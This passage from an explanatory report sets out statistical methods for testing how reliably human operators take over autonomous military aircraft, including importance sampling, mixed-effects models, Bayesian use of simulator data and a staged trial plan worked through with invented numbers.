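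The causes of crashes may also differ from those of near misses. An extreme-value analysis of the 100-Car Study, a US project that recorded everyday driving, found a severe discrepancy between near-crashes and crashes in which a driver hit the vehicle ahead. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* gives more support to using near-crashes as evidence on events of moderate and high severity, but calls for further work on extreme crashes. Aviation researchers also use extreme-value analysis. *Data-driven mid-air collision risk modelling using extreme-value theory* (Figuet, Monstein and colleagues, 2023) combined peaks over threshold with simulation to study collisions between aircraft.

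None of this research tests whether handoff margins predict failed military handoffs. A trial with 288 takeovers also has much less data than *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches*, which used measurements from 4,189 lane changes. A handoff team can use an extreme-value model to check whether a normal curve underestimates the failure rate, but it shouldn't present the model's estimate as a demonstrated failure rate.

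### Making takeovers harder, then correcting for it

Another way to learn about failures is to cause more of them. The team can run more takeovers in difficult conditions, then weight the results to match how often those conditions occur in service. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_iF_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\text{share of that condition in service}}{\text{share of that condition in the trial}}$$

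where N is the number of takeovers and Fᵢ is 1 if takeover i fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose strong crosswinds affect 5% of takeovers in service, and the team gives them half of the trial:

| | Calm air | Strong crosswind |
|---|---|---|
| Share in service | 95% | 5% |
| Share in the trial | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each takeover | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Failures | 1 of 144 | 12 of 144 |

Thirteen of the 288 takeovers (4.5%) failed. After weighting, the estimated failure rate in service is 1.1%. The one failure in calm air contributes more to this estimate than the 12 in crosswinds combined. Without it, the estimate would be 0.4%, and a second calm-air failure would raise it to 1.7%. The method therefore gives a precise estimate only if most failures in service happen in the conditions that the team made more common in the trial.

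The weights also need to be right. If crosswinds affect 10% of takeovers instead of 5%, the estimate rises from 1.1% to 1.5%. Road researchers can estimate these shares from recorded traffic, but nobody has such records for a future war. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) explains that the estimate is unbiased when the test covers everything that can happen in service. If the team never tests in rain, no weighting can account for the failures that rain causes.

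This approach has greatly reduced the testing needed in simulations of self-driving cars. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, made other drivers cut in dangerously more often and estimated that 1,000 simulated miles exposed a car to as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million real ones. The size of the reduction depends on the comparison and the method, and *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) reports 86.1% fewer tests. Unlike a simulated car, which doesn't learn to expect the next dangerous driver, an operator who has had five crosswind takeovers in an hour will be ready for the sixth.

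Hard scenarios also help the team find problems, even if it can't weight them. But in its 2013 memo, DOT&E calls a test of only the most stressing cases "a risky approach". If every hard takeover combines crosswind, a short time budget and a noisy radio, the team can't tell which of them caused a failure. The test should include some takeovers with each difficulty alone.

### Separating operators from scenarios

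A mixed-effects model estimates how much of the variation in margins comes from operators and how much from scenarios. For operator i in scenario j, it might be

$$M_{ij}=\mu+(d+b_i)\,x+a_i+c_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here μ is the average margin with the current display, x is 1 for the new display and 0 for the current one, and d is the average effect of the new display. The term aᵢ is how much better or worse than average the operator is, bᵢ is how much more or less than average the new display helps that operator, cⱼ is how easy the scenario is, and ε covers everything else.

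This matters for the invented trial because every operator uses both displays. Suppose the total variance of 4 (the square of the 2-second standard deviation) is made up of 1.0 from operators, 0.6 from scenarios and 2.4 from everything else. If the team balances the scenarios across the displays, the operator and scenario parts cancel out of the comparison, and power rises from 64% to about 85%. But if the new display's benefit also varies between operators with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, power falls to about 70%, and a team that left bᵢ out of the model would be overconfident.

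The model assumes that the operators and scenarios are a representative sample of those in service. Two dozen operators may be enough to estimate how much operators differ, but four scenarios give very little information about how much scenarios differ. If the model contains only margins, it also fails to account for missed requests, just as a simple average does.

Power formulas become unreliable when a trial combines repeated takeovers, several scenarios and operators who never respond. The team can instead simulate the trial on a computer, using a procedure that Lillard describes for censored data and that a handoff team could adapt:

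1. Choose plausible values for the average margin, the differences between operators and scenarios, and the chance of a missed request.
2. Add the smallest difference between displays that would matter.
3. Generate a complete set of invented results, with missed requests marked as censored.
4. Analyse them exactly as the team plans to analyse the real ones, and note whether the difference is statistically significant.
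5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.

The team should then run the simulation again with no difference between the displays. Lillard warns that an analysis with little data and many censored runs can produce more false positives than its nominal 5%. DOT&E suggests basing the starting values on data from older systems, modelling and simulation, and engineering judgement. Any of these can be wrong, so the team should try pessimistic values too.

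### Borrowing from earlier simulator data

The team may already have data on hundreds of simulated takeovers when it starts live trials. The Department of Defense's manual for operational tests tells testers to make the most of all relevant data, including simulation results. A Bayesian analysis can do this by turning the earlier results into a prior, which describes what the team believes about the failure rate before the live trial, and then updating that prior with the live results.

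A large simulator study can drown out a small live trial. Suppose an earlier simulator study had 500 takeovers without a failure, and the live trial has 100 takeovers. The table shows the failure rate the analysis would rule out with 95% probability. The analysis starts from a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, and assumes takeovers are independent.

| Weight of a simulator takeover relative to a live one | Limit if no live takeovers fail | Limit if 3 live takeovers fail |
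|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

By giving the simulator results full weight, the team could claim a failure rate below 1.3% even though three of its 100 live takeovers had failed. The team should have noticed that the simulator and live results conflict. If the simulator were a good guide, the chance of three or more failures in 100 live takeovers would be only about 0.4%.

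The team should publish the whole table, choose its main weight before the live trial, and set a rule for dropping the simulator data if the results conflict. If the team's claim holds only at a weight of 100%, the evidence comes mainly from the simulator. DOT&E's *Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques* sensibly asks testers to state in their plans which information they will carry forward, how they will analyse it and what testing remains. The Pentagon appears to have withdrawn this older guidance.

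### A staged plan for the invented trial

No single trial can cheaply choose a display, find unexpected failures and demonstrate a failure rate. The team can do these jobs in sequence.

The team should start with margins, because a trial with a feasible number of operators can detect a difference in margins between two displays. Under the assumptions of the mixed-effects example, a trial in which 30 operators each complete six takeovers on each display, 360 in total, has about an 80% chance of detecting the 0.545-second difference. The team should compare the spread and the smallest margins as well as the average, and record first looks. It should also investigate every missed request before choosing a display. If the display with the better margins has more missed requests, the team should fix that display's alert and test again.

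Next, 12 new operators each do five hard takeovers with the chosen display. These could include short time budgets, rejected takeover commands, radio noise over the tone, and faults that the autonomy doesn't detect. If a type of failure occurs in 5% of such takeovers, the 60 trials have about a 95% chance of showing it at least once. They produce a list of failures to fix, not a failure rate. If a fix changes the display substantially, the team should repeat a smaller version of the margin comparison.

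The team then freezes the design and counts failures in conditions that represent service. As the previous section showed, six takeovers by each of 48 new operators, with no failures, would support a claim that fewer than 1.5% of takeovers fail, if the correlation within operators is 0.1. The team would be wiser to allow for one failure and plan to claim a limit of 2.5%. A design with a true failure rate of 0.1% then has about a 97% chance of passing, compared with 75% if the team allows no failures.

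The team should state the conditions in its claim: at 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of takeovers fail when trained operators use this display in these scenarios and know that requests will come. Its only data on surprised operators come from the 48 first takeovers, and even if all of them succeed, the team can rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

The three stages take 708 takeovers, fewer than the 1,000 the fleet would make in its first year. If the aircraft in service log every request, first look and margin, the team can check its claim against data from operators who weren't expecting a test, and may find missed requests that were too rare to appear in the trial.
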